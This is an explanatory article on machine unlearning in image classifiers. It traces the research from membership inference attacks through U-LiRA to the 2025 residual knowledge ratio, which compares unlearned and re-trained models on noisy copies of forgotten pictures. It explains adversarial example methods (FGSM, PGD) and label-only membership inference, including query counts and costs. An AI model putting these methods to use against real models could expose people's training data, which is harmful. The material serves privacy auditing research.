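# Residual knowledge in unlearned classifiers: testing for traces of forgotten training examples with small perturbations

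## What it means for a classifier to forget a training example

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Unlearning can leave a trace of the forgotten examples in such a classifier, called residual knowledge, which can be detected by slightly altering a forgotten picture and classifying it again.

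Suppose a classifier is trained on thousands of images from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. An unlearning method then adjusts it to forget one training image, a photograph of an airplane. A second classifier is trained from scratch without that photograph. Both classifiers label the photograph "airplane". Someone then makes a hundred copies of it and adds random noise to each, too faint for a person to notice. The first classifier labels 95 of the copies "airplane", but the second labels only 70 that way.

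Those two counts are only illustrative, but *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the bank JPMorganChase, reports the same pattern in more than 8% of 2,000 forgotten airplane photographs in one experiment. It measures residual knowledge as the ratio of the two success rates. An earlier workshop paper, *Are We Really Unlearning?* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), describes a stranger case, in which the adjusted classifier gets the forgotten photograph itself wrong but still labels nearby copies correctly.

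Whether either case counts as a failure to forget depends on what forgetting means. A classifier can forget a training picture and still correctly identify what it shows.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

The classifiers are neural networks, formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and works through the examples in small batches. For each batch, the training procedure computes how changing each weight would affect the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The airplane example contributes to one such adjustment on every pass through the data, and each later adjustment starts from the weights that the earlier ones produced. By the end, its influence is spread over the whole network, and deleting the file from a database doesn't change any of the weights.

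Nobody knows how to remove that influence cleanly after training. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an open problem to trace, accurately and efficiently, how some training data affects a deep network's weights. The safe course is to throw the model away and train a new one without the airplane.

The *forget set* holds the examples that the model should forget, and the *retain set* holds the rest of the training data. The *original model* is trained on both sets, while the *re-trained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The *unlearned model* is the original model after an unlearning method has altered it. The re-trained model serves as the reference because the forget set had no effect on its weights, so if it classifies a forgotten picture correctly, that can't be because it was trained on the picture.

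Re-training is slow. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hsu and colleagues, it took 137 passes through the data, against 10 for a simple unlearning method that continues training the original model on the retain set. This is manageable for a small network, but much less so for a large one or when deletion requests, which data protection law allows people to make, keep arriving. A 2023 competition at the NeurIPS conference gave 1,121 teams a realistic version of the problem, in which a model guesses age from photographs of faces and a group of users want their pictures removed. Triantafillou and colleagues report that the organisers capped the running time at roughly a fifth of what re-training would take.

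There are two broad ways to reduce the computation that full re-training requires. *Exact unlearning* still re-trains, but tries to re-train less. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, describes the best-known scheme, SISA, which divides the training data into shards so that a deletion affects only the parts of the system that learned from the relevant shard. The saving disappears if the forget set has members in every shard. *Approximate unlearning*, the kind that residual knowledge concerns, keeps the original weights and edits them, for instance by training further on the retain set, increasing the loss on the forget set, or adding noise to the weights. It takes little computation, but does not by itself guarantee that the result resembles a re-trained model.

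### A re-trained model still gets most forgotten pictures right

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny tested a model re-trained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures. It correctly labeled 94.49% of the forgotten pictures and 94.33% of the test pictures. The two figures should be nearly the same, because both sets of pictures are new to the re-trained model. It can still label a forgotten picture of an airplane correctly because it has learned from thousands of other airplane pictures.

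So a model that mislabels every forgotten airplane has not forgotten them in the required sense, because it behaves quite differently from a model that never trained on them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as removing only the *additional* knowledge that came from training on the forget set. It gives the example of a data set of shapes with many circles and few stars. A new model trained without two of the circles and one of the stars still gets those circles right, because many others remain, but gets the star wrong.

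Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score makes the difference between the circles and the star precise. It is the probability that a model assigns an example its given label when the training data includes that example, minus the probability when the training data leaves it out. An ordinary airplane might score 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02. A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" would score close to 1, since a network can learn that label only from that picture. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that when the examples in a forget set are barely memorised, an unlearning method should leave the model unchanged.

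That conclusion seems a little hasty, because the memorisation score counts only right and wrong answers, and a network also gives each answer a degree of confidence. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that re-trained models are much more confident on pictures they trained on than on new ones. An original model and a re-trained model can both label the airplane correctly, the original with near certainty and the re-trained one with less confidence. Residual knowledge is a similar difference, which the label of the unaltered picture may not show.

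Everything so far concerns *sample unlearning*, where the forget set contains some examples of a class and the retain set keeps others. In *class unlearning*, the forget set contains every example of the class. Hsu and colleagues ran both on CIFAR-10. When they removed half of the airplanes (2,000 of the 4,000 they used for training), the re-trained model misclassified 9.47% of the forgotten ones. When they removed all 4,000, it misclassified 100%, because it was trained without any examples labeled "airplane" and so could not predict that label. Only in class unlearning does forgetting an example coincide with misclassifying it, so results from one setting are weak evidence about the other.

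### What (ε, δ)-unlearning requires

"Behaves like a re-trained model" needs a definition that accounts for randomness in training. The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different networks. Re-training therefore has a probability distribution over the models it might produce, rather than a single model to match, and training followed by unlearning has another distribution.

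The usual definition compares these two distributions. Write A for a model that comes out of re-training and U for one that comes out of unlearning. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[A ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ.

No property of a model may be much more likely under one procedure than under the other. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. This definition takes its form from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's record can affect a published result. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) compares the forget set to the private data and the retain set to the public data.

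Suppose R is the set of models that label one particular noisy copy of the airplane correctly, and 40% of re-training runs give such a model. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, then e^ε is about 1.105. The first inequality allows at most 1.105 × 0.40 + 0.01, or about 45%, of unlearning runs to give such a model, and the second requires at least (0.40 − 0.01) / 1.105, or about 35%. With ε = 1, the lower limit falls to about 14% and the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it has no effect. The allowance δ matters most for rare outcomes, because an outcome that never happens under re-training may still happen in up to 1% of unlearning runs.

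When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which is the formal meaning of exact unlearning, as the survey *SoK* (2026) notes. Two models drawn from identical distributions can still differ. If unlearning is perfect and the 40% figure still holds, an unlearned model and an independently drawn re-trained model each have a 40% chance of labelling the noisy copy correctly. The chance that only the unlearned model gets it right is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, and the chance that only the re-trained model does is the same. So 48% of such pairs disagree about this copy even though the unlearning is perfect. Because a single pair can't show how far apart the distributions are, the organisers of the NeurIPS competition estimated this by producing many models of each kind with different random seeds.

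Whether anyone can prove such a guarantee also depends on the model. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) credits the definition to Ginart and colleagues, whose 2019 work dealt with k-means, a simple method for sorting data into clusters. In 2020, Guo and colleagues published certificates for linear and logistic regression. Triantafillou and colleagues point out in their competition report that for most approximate methods on deep networks, nobody knows the values of ε and δ from theory. Researchers have to judge those methods by experiment, such as the one with noisy copies of the airplane.

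### Decision boundaries and small changes to a picture

A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier computes a score for each of the ten classes at every point in that space and returns the class with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, one or more for each label. The *decision boundary* is the surface where the regions meet and the predicted label changes.

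Two models can agree on nearly every real photograph and still have decision boundaries in slightly different places. Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example, a small network that sorts 150 iris flowers into three species by four measurements. The boundaries of its unlearned and re-trained versions run close together, with small gaps between them. Both versions can give a forgotten flower near a gap the same label, yet label some nearby points differently. Testing whether this also happens around a photograph requires changing the photograph slightly and comparing the models' labels again.

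Two measures of how far a changed picture is from the original are common. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's 3,072 values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), changing every value by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03. Changing one value by 0.5 and leaving the rest alone gives 0.5 on both measures, so this second picture is closer to the original by the ℓ2 norm but much further away by the ℓ∞ norm.

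The simplest way to move a picture is to add *random noise*. A program draws a separate random number for each value from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to that value. The symbol τ stands for the nominal size of a perturbation. In the noise experiments of Hsu and colleagues, τ is the standard deviation of that bell curve. With τ = 0.03, about a third of the values change by more than 0.03, and the whole picture moves an ℓ2 distance of about 1.66.

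The other two methods choose the direction on purpose. They come from research on *adversarial examples*, inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. In the best-known case, a change too faint to notice turns a network's answer for a photograph of a panda into "gibbon". The method behind it is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It uses the same kind of calculation as training, with the roles reversed. The weights θ stay fixed, and the gradient shows how the loss L would change with each value of the picture x, given its true label y. FGSM then moves every value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

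x′ = x + τ · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Suppose the gradient for three of the values is 0.2, −0.01 and 0.5. With τ = 0.03, FGSM changes them by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, and the loss rises by roughly 0.03 × (0.2 + 0.01 + 0.5), or 0.021. The method uses only the sign of each entry because, when the largest single change is limited, changing every value by the full limit raises the loss most, at least while the loss is roughly linear. Over 3,072 values, the small increases add up. One type of network in the 2014 paper mislabelled 89.4% of the pictures altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A *targeted* version subtracts the gradient for some other label instead, which moves the picture toward that label.

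The straight-line assumption fails over longer distances, so *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes several small steps and computes a fresh gradient after each. If a step carries the picture outside the permitted radius, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point, which for the ℓ∞ norm means trimming any change larger than τ. Hsu and colleagues use steps of 2/255, so at a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03) four steps in a constant direction reach the limit, and later steps can only adjust the direction. They also start each run from a random point inside the radius, so repeated runs can give different copies, whereas FGSM always gives the same one. PGD also works with the ℓ2 norm, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny uses with 50 steps.

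The same τ therefore has very different effects for noise and for an attack. At τ = 0.03, noise and FGSM both move the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 1.66. Noise spreads this movement randomly over all 3,072 dimensions, so it typically moves the picture only about 0.03 along any one direction, such as the shortest path to the boundary. FGSM directs as much of the movement as it can toward raising the loss. Because noise samples the ordinary surroundings of a picture, a boundary that is close on only one side may hardly affect the result, whereas an attack tries to move the picture toward that side.

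## 2020 to 2024: boundary distance and the first tests of forgetting

Two older lines of research lead up to the test with noisy copies. The first began in 2020, when researchers found that a classifier's labels for altered copies of a picture can reveal whether it trained on that picture. In the second, researchers looked for ways to check whether an unlearning method had worked, and most of their tests used the forgotten pictures unaltered.

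### Inferring training data from labels alone

A *membership inference attack* is a procedure for guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a correct guess can be harmful by itself with a model trained on cancer patients, where knowing that someone is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

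The early attacks on classifiers relied on networks being more confident on their training examples than on other examples. An attacker who could see the confidence scores guessed that an example was in the training set whenever its top score was high enough. The obvious defence is to hide or distort the scores. MemGuard, for example, changes the scores but never the predicted label.

With labels alone, the only known method was the crude *gap attack*, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. When half of the examples are members, its accuracy is

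1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

If a model labels all of its training pictures and 80% of new ones correctly, the attacker is right 60% of the time. But the gap attack can't distinguish between two pictures that the model labels correctly, and the model labels most forgotten pictures correctly.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues and, independently, Li and Zhang (2020) in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* got around this by replacing confidence with distance from the decision boundary. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, anyone who can measure this distance can work out the exact confidence. The model computes a score s = w·x + b from the input x, its weights w and a constant b. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^−s), and the distance from x to the boundary is s/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If ‖w‖ = 5, an input with s = 2.5 lies 0.5 from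 the boundary and gets a confidence of 92.4%, while one with s = 5 lies 1 away and gets 99.3%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relationship to hold for deep networks, which are often close to linear near the data.

The attack is then a threshold rule. The attacker guesses that the example x with true label y was in the training data if

dist(x, y) > c,

and sets the distance to zero if the model mislabels x. To choose c, the attacker trains a *shadow model* on similar data, and so knows which examples that model has seen.

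Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated the distance in three ways. The first is a *white-box* attack, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and uses them to search for the nearest picture that the model mislabels. Real attackers seldom have such access, so this attack served as a benchmark.

The second way needs only the model's labels. A program called HopSkipJump starts from a random picture that the model labels differently from the original. It then moves along the decision boundary to get closer to the original. This matched the white-box benchmark with about 2,500 queries per picture, which would have cost about 25 cents at one commercial service.

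The third way is to add random noise to many copies of the picture and count how many the model still labels correctly. This measures distance because, if the boundary is flat, only the noise along the shortest path to it affects the label. For noise of size τ, the share of correct labels is then Φ(d/τ), where d is the distance to the boundary and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With τ = 0.03, a distance of 0.05 gives about 95% and a distance of 0.016 gives about 70%. The two classifiers in the opening airplane example had these shares, so if their boundaries were flat, the unlearned model's would lie about three times as far from the photograph as the re-trained model's. Real boundaries curve, so the formula is only a rough guide to distance. With fewer than 300 queries per picture, the noise method outperformed the other label-only attacks.

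The table gives the accuracy of these attacks when half of the examples are members, so that random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Gap attack | Confidence attack | Label-only distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (pictures in 100 classes) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% (boundary walking) |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% (boundary walking) |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% (noise) |
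| Texas (hospital records) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% (noise) |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% (noise) |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% (noise) |

Attacks that used only labels therefore worked nearly as well as attacks that used full confidence scores, and sometimes better. MemGuard reduced the confidence attack to 50% on the four sets of records but had no effect on the noise attack.

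Choquette-Choo and colleagues also ran a side experiment that bears closely on unlearning. They trained a network on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures and shifted copies of each, a common way to reduce *overfitting*, the tendency to do much better on training examples than on new ones. Shifts of up to five pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the confidence and distance attacks, but they strengthened an attack that used the labels of shifted copies. So the trace of a training example can become weaker at the example itself while becoming stronger at nearby inputs.

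### How much the distance reveals

The signal looks very strong in some of these experiments. In the most overfitted of Li and Zhang's six CIFAR-10 models, training pictures had to move an average ℓ2 distance of 1.0755 before their label changed, while other pictures had to move only 0.1102. The difference was smaller for their second measure, the *certified radius*, which is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary that they estimated by adding noise many times. In the same model, it averaged 0.1814 for training pictures and 0.0909 for the rest. In another CIFAR-10 model, the two averages were 0.1036 and 0.1032, and in one model trained on faces, the average was lower for training pictures than for the rest.

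Much of the attacks' apparent success also comes from pictures that the model gets wrong. On CIFAR-100, the distance attack beat random guessing by 38 points, but the gap attack alone beat it by 33.5. That 33.5-point lead implies that the model was 67 points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones, which is extreme overfitting. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, therefore proposed testing only on pictures that the model labels correctly, and found that most earlier label-only attacks then failed to separate members from non-members. HopSkipJump was also unreliable. When Xu ran it ten times on the same pictures, only about half the runs came close to the shortest distance.

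No single distance threshold suits all pictures. A plain airplane against a blue sky may lie far from the boundary in any model, and a strange one may lie close to it even in a model that trained on it. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two claims. The first, which earlier attacks relied on, is that training pictures lie farther from the boundary than other pictures on average. The second is that a given picture lies farther from the boundary in a model that trained on it than in a model that did not.

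Peng and colleagues built their attack on the comparison for each picture. They train their own models on separate data and use them to alter the picture step by step until one of these models loses confidence in the correct label. The change should then be just large enough to fool a model that never saw the picture. If the target model still labels the altered picture correctly, they guess that it trained on the original. On CIFAR-10, 96.2% of their "member" guesses were right, with a single query per picture. The older boundary attacks managed 61% to 71%, with hundreds or thousands of queries. Each figure is the best that the attack achieved while still finding more than 1% of the members, so an attacker might identify few members, but with near certainty. The comparison for each picture is also the one that matters for unlearning, because the re-trained model never saw the forgotten picture.

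In 2022, Ganesh Del Grosso and colleagues used the distance to an adversarial example, assuming full access to the model. Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (2022) that distance misses part of the signal, because classifiers form narrow peaks of confidence around their training examples. Their measure adds up every rise and fall in confidence along a straight line from the picture to the adversarial example. If confidence goes from 0.99 to 0.80 and then to 0.55, the total is 0.44. On a publicly available CIFAR-10 network, this measure reached an AUC of 0.59, against 0.54 for distance. AUC is the chance that a random member of the training set gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. Both results are poor, and much worse than those for models that researchers had deliberately trained on small data sets.

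Little had changed by 2025. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted how many steps an attack takes to change the label, on the grounds that members and non-members can lie at similar distances from the boundary. When only predicted labels were available, the step count and the distance performed almost equally well, with AUCs from about 0.61 to 0.86 depending on the network and the data. For one CIFAR-10 network, the AUC was 0.731 for the step count and 0.728 for the distance. According to *XposedMIA* (2026), some newer attacks reduce the number of queries to between 10 and 50 per example by learning typical distances from shadow models.

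Tests with equal numbers of members and non-members also make an attack look more reliable than it would be if members were rarer. If an attack flags 80% of members and 20% of non-members, 80% of its flags are correct when half of the examples are members, but only about 31% are correct when a tenth are. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) applied the one-in-ten assumption to 61 combinations of attack and data set, and at least 95% of the flags were correct in only 16 of them. Boundary distance is thus evidence of training, but usually weak evidence about any one picture unless there is something to compare it with.

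### Checking the forgotten examples themselves

Unlearning researchers compared unlearned models with re-trained ones, but in fairly simple ways. The most basic check compares how many of the forgotten pictures each model labels correctly. Equal counts are weak evidence of forgetting, because two models can both get 94% of the pictures right but fail on different ones, and the count doesn't measure the models' confidence.

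Comparing the weights directly doesn't help much either. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024, *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*).

So researchers turned to membership inference. In one common version, the tester fits a simple classifier to tell half of the forget set from an equal number of test pictures, using the unlearned model's loss on each picture. The tester then tries the classifier on held-out pictures from both sets. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, the forgotten pictures look like pictures the model never saw. In another version, the tester fits a classifier to separate the retain set from the test set, then checks which of the two the forgotten pictures resemble. Hayes and colleagues call these *population attacks*, because they apply one rule to every example.

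In 2020, Aditya Golatkar and colleagues proposed a different check, the *relearning time*. The tester trains the unlearned model on the forget set again and counts the passes through the data until its loss on that set returns to the original model's level. A quick return suggests that the weights still held information that the model's answers didn't show. This count, too, means little without the re-trained model's count for comparison, because that model would also learn ordinary airplanes quickly. Researchers returned to relearning in 2025 and 2026 with more elaborate experiments.

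### Planting a trace before unlearning

A failure to forget an ordinary picture is hard to detect with any of these checks, because the picture changes the model so little. One solution is to give the forget set an effect that the tester can recognise.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues did this in 2022 with the *interclass confusion* test. Before training, the tester swaps the labels of some pictures from two classes, such as cats and dogs. The original model learns to confuse the two, and the wrongly labelled pictures become the forget set. A re-trained model is trained only on the remaining pictures, which have correct labels and so don't teach it to confuse cats and dogs. If the unlearned model still confuses them, the forget set must still be affecting it, and the tester can see this in new pictures as well as in the forgotten ones. Suppose the original model confuses 30% of new cat and dog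 pictures, the re-trained model 5% and the unlearned model 20%. Then 15 of the 25 percentage points of extra confusion remain after unlearning.

In this test, several popular approximate methods did worse than two simple baselines that Goel and colleagues introduced. Both baselines change only the layers nearest the output. One continues training those layers on the retain set, while the other resets them and then retrains them. But a method that does better than others on a planted error may still do poorly on other tests. When Hayes and colleagues later tested the first baseline on ordinary pictures, with the number of layers they chose, it barely reduced the risk of identification for most of the forget set.

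In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts training examples, either to make the model worse in general (an *indiscriminate* attack) or to produce a wrong answer on a particular input (a *targeted* attack). A developer who discovers the corrupted examples would like to unlearn them and recover the model that clean data would have produced. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and large language models, using indiscriminate attacks, targeted attacks and a new attack based on Gaussian noise. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a relatively large computing budget. Pawelczyk and colleagues pointed out that some of the same methods had looked effective in earlier evaluations, including membership inference.

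This result undermines the older tests, since a method that leaves a model poisoned has clearly not reproduced the re-trained model. It is weaker evidence about the airplane photograph, because a poisoner chooses examples for their effect on the model. Pictures with swapped labels, like the cat labelled "chair", would often have far higher memorisation scores than an ordinary airplane. An unlearning method could therefore fail on poison and still remove all or most of the small influence of a clean photograph.

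### U-LiRA and what averages hide

Hayes and colleagues used ordinary images and changed the attack instead. Their attack, *U-LiRA*, adapts LiRA to unlearning. LiRA is a strong membership inference attack that builds a separate rule for each example.

Separate rules help because an average can hide errors on individual forgotten pictures. Suppose re-trained models, which never saw either picture, give the correct label a confidence of 0.30 for an odd-looking dog and 0.95 for a typical one. After unlearning, the figures are 0.60 and 0.65. The average is 0.625 both times, so a test of averages detects no difference, even though the unlearned model is far too confident about the odd-looking dog and far too unsure about the typical one.

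To detect this, U-LiRA first trains many shadow models for each picture. Some train on the picture and then unlearn it, and the others never see it. The attacker records the confidence p that each model gives the correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. A bell curve fitted to each group of values then shows what to expect from each history. For a new model with value v, the probability that it once trained on the picture is

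f_unlearned(v) / (f_unlearned(v) + f_unseen(v)),

where the two f's are the heights of the curves at v. If the curves have means of 2 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 2.5 gives a probability of 73%. If unlearning were perfect, the curves would coincide and the answer would always be 50%.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training pictures. From each network they unlearned 40 different forget sets of 200 pictures, all from one class, giving 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these models to build the attack, with 128 shadow models of each kind for every picture, and attacked the other half. They compared it with the strongest population attack they could find.

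Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The population attack's accuracy fell below 55% against the two best methods, which suggested that both had nearly succeeded. One of these methods, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while keeping those on the retain set close. The other continues training on the retain set and penalises large weights, so that many shrink toward zero. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population attack's, so 5 points above chance would become 10 to 15. Both attacks ranked the methods similarly, so a test that needs little compute may still be good enough for choosing between methods, although it makes all of them look safer than they are.

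Results varied more between individual pictures than the averages suggest, and every method left some forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. SCRUB and the weight-penalty method also made more than half of the pictures in the retain set easier to identify, and a method that raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set did so for nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training on the retain set caused this, since it can increase overfitting.

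They trace the failures on the forget set partly to timing. Pictures need different amounts of unlearning, but the methods apply one schedule to all of them. SCRUB, for instance, stops when its accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on comparable unseen pictures. By then it may have unlearned some pictures too little and others too much. Unlearning a picture too much, or *over-unlearning*, also reveals that it was in the forget set, because the model does worse on it than a re-trained model would.

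The clearest case was a language model that had memorised 100 random strings. After two passes of further training without the strings, an attacker could hardly tell that the model had ever been trained on them. From the third pass on, the strings became easier to identify, and by the tenth U-LiRA identified them as accurately as before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by no longer unlearning a string once its probability was as low as in models never trained on it. The string's probability often kept falling anyway, apparently because unlearning the other strings affected it, and U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

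U-LiRA requires many models and assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure and has similar data, as few real attackers would. If a bell curve fits the shadow models' values badly, the attack makes unlearning look more successful than it is. Chance also affects the results, even with so many models. For one picture, the attack wrongly classified 10 of 100 unlearned models as never having trained on it, although the models differed only in the order of their batches.

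Still, U-LiRA was much closer than the earlier checks to the formal definition of unlearning, because it compares many unlearned models with many that never saw the example. But it compares them only on the unaltered picture. The label-only attacks did test altered copies of a picture, but they were meant to find out whether a model had trained on it, and they involved no unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues altered pictures before training, whereas Hsu and colleagues would alter them only after training on clean ones. None of the earlier tests had compared an unlearned model with a re-trained one on slightly changed copies of a forgotten picture.

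## 2025: the perturbation test and the residual knowledge ratio

Hsu and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 and presented it in a spotlight talk at an ICLR workshop on challenges in applied deep learning. They called the effect residual knowledge and described a stranger form of it, in which the unlearned model misclassifies the forgotten picture. According to their abstract, this model still correctly classifies nearby copies that a re-trained model "does not recognize at all".

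Later that year, Hsu and colleagues published a longer paper at NeurIPS, with two more co-authors. Compared with the workshop abstract, its abstract adds a formal definition, a claim that the effect is inevitable when inputs have many dimensions, and a training method called RURK that is meant to suppress it. It also covers the milder effect in the opening airplane example, where the re-trained model only has to fail on some of the copies that the unlearned model gets right.

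The milder effect is much easier to find. With enough noise, almost any re-trained model mislabels some copies of almost any picture, and a second model will usually get a few of those right. How often this happens is therefore more informative than whether it ever happens, and the NeurIPS paper introduces a ratio to measure that frequency.

Other researchers use "residual knowledge" differently. Xuan and Li use the phrase in the title of a 2025 paper about an attack that, according to Hsu and colleagues, makes an unlearned model's outputs on forgotten examples resemble the original model's. For language models, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) defines residual knowledge as the information about the forgotten data that the internal representations of the original and unlearned models share. This definition does not involve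 a re-trained model.

### From disagreement to a ratio

Take the forgotten airplane x with its true label y, one unlearned model m and one re-trained model a. Make a slightly changed copy x′ and give it to both. With ten classes, there are 100 possible pairs of answers. The models agree in ten of these pairs and disagree in the other 90. In nine of the 90, the unlearned model is right and the re-trained model is wrong:

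m(x′) = y and a(x′) ≠ y.

This event interests Hsu and colleagues because it suggests that the unlearned model's decision boundary still holds a trace of the airplane. In another nine pairs, only the re-trained model is right. In the remaining 72, both models are wrong but give different labels.

Hsu and colleagues refer to any difference between the two labels on a changed copy as *adversarial disagreement*, even when the change is random noise. They found it hard to control with many classes, since it depends on every combination of labels. They therefore replaced it with a ratio that uses only the true label:

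r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y].

The numerator is the chance that the unlearned model labels a random copy correctly, and the denominator is the same chance for the re-trained model. Both models are fixed, so only the copy is random. In (ε, δ)-unlearning, by contrast, the probabilities are taken over all the models that training might produce. The ratio is specific to one pair of models and the area around one picture, and a different training run could give a different ratio.

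The event itself doesn't appear in the formula, but the two are closely related. Copies that both models get right add equally to both chances, so they cancel when one chance is subtracted from the other:

Pr[only m is right] − Pr[only a is right] = (r − 1) · Pr[a(x′) = y].

The ratio is above 1 exactly when copies that only the unlearned model classifies correctly are more common than copies that only the re-trained model classifies correctly. A ratio above 1 therefore proves that some copies of the first kind exist. A ratio of 1 or below doesn't rule them out, because copies of the second kind may be just as common or more so.

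Hsu and colleagues average the ratios of all the pictures in a forget set, so a few very large ratios can dominate the result. They consider an average above 1 the main privacy risk, because the unlearned model recognises altered copies of forgotten pictures more often than a model that never trained on those pictures. They call an average below 1 "more tolerable", since the unlearned model has lost the ability to recognise them. They also claim that the ratio can equal 1 only if the two models are the same, which they equate with exact unlearning.

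Their reading of values below 1 seems too lenient. Hayes and colleagues found with U-LiRA that unusually poor performance on a picture can also reveal that someone asked for the picture to be removed. The lenient reading does have a practical reason, though. Unlearning is meant to avoid re-training, so a developer normally has no re-trained model for comparison and can limit the ratio only by lowering the numerator, without knowing the value at which to stop.

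### Counting correct labels on 100 copies

The two chances can't be calculated exactly, so Hsu and colleagues estimate them by sampling. For each forgotten picture and each perturbation radius τ, the test has four steps:

1. Make 100 changed copies of the picture, each with its own random draw.
2. Give the same 100 copies to the unlearned model and the re-trained model.
3. Count how many copies each model labels correctly.
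4. Divide the unlearned model's count by the re-trained model's count.

If the unlearned model gets 80 copies right and the re-trained model gets 50, the estimate is 80/50 = 1.6. For the airplane in the opening example, with counts of 95 and 70, it is about 1.36. The estimate is undefined if the re-trained model gets every copy wrong. Taken literally, the phrase "at all" in the workshop abstract would describe this case.

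The test doesn't require either model to label the original picture correctly, so it also covers the stranger case from the workshop. Suppose both models mislabel the photograph, but the unlearned model's boundary is only 0.01 away and the re-trained model's is 0.05 away. If the boundaries are flat, the share of correct labels is again Φ(d/τ), with d negative because the picture is on the wrong side. With noise of size 0.03, about 37 of 100 copies land in the unlearned model's airplane region, but only about 5 land in the re-trained model's, so the ratio is 7.4.

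With only 100 copies, the estimate is fairly rough. If the true chances are 80% and 50%, its standard error is between about 0.14 and 0.21, so another batch of copies could easily give 1.4 or 1.8 instead of 1.6. The error is smallest when both models tend to succeed on the same copies, because an easy batch then raises both counts together. This is a good reason to give both models the same copies.

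The ratio also depends heavily on the re-trained model's accuracy. If the re-trained model gets 94 of the 100 copies right, the ratio can't exceed 100/94, or about 1.06, even if the unlearned model labels all 100 correctly. If the re-trained model gets 2 right and the unlearned model gets 4, the ratio is 2, so a gap of two copies can look far more serious than a gap of six. Since re-trained models label most ordinary forgotten pictures correctly, a ratio only slightly above 1 under weak noise may be close to the largest possible value.

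### How far the noise moves a picture

In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues use random noise generated with the Torchattacks software library (Kim, 2020). After adding the noise, the library's function clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so a pure white pixel can only become darker.

This procedure differs from the formal definition, which draws the copies from a ball of radius τ around the picture. For random noise, Hsu and colleagues measure that ball in the ℓ2 norm, so with τ = 0.03 every copy would be at most 0.03 from the original. But in the experiments τ applies to each colour value separately. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.66, or about 55 times the nominal radius. The distance hardly varies because the random changes average out over the picture's many colour values. Nearly all copies are between 1.60 and 1.73 from the original, in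 a thin shell far outside the ball.

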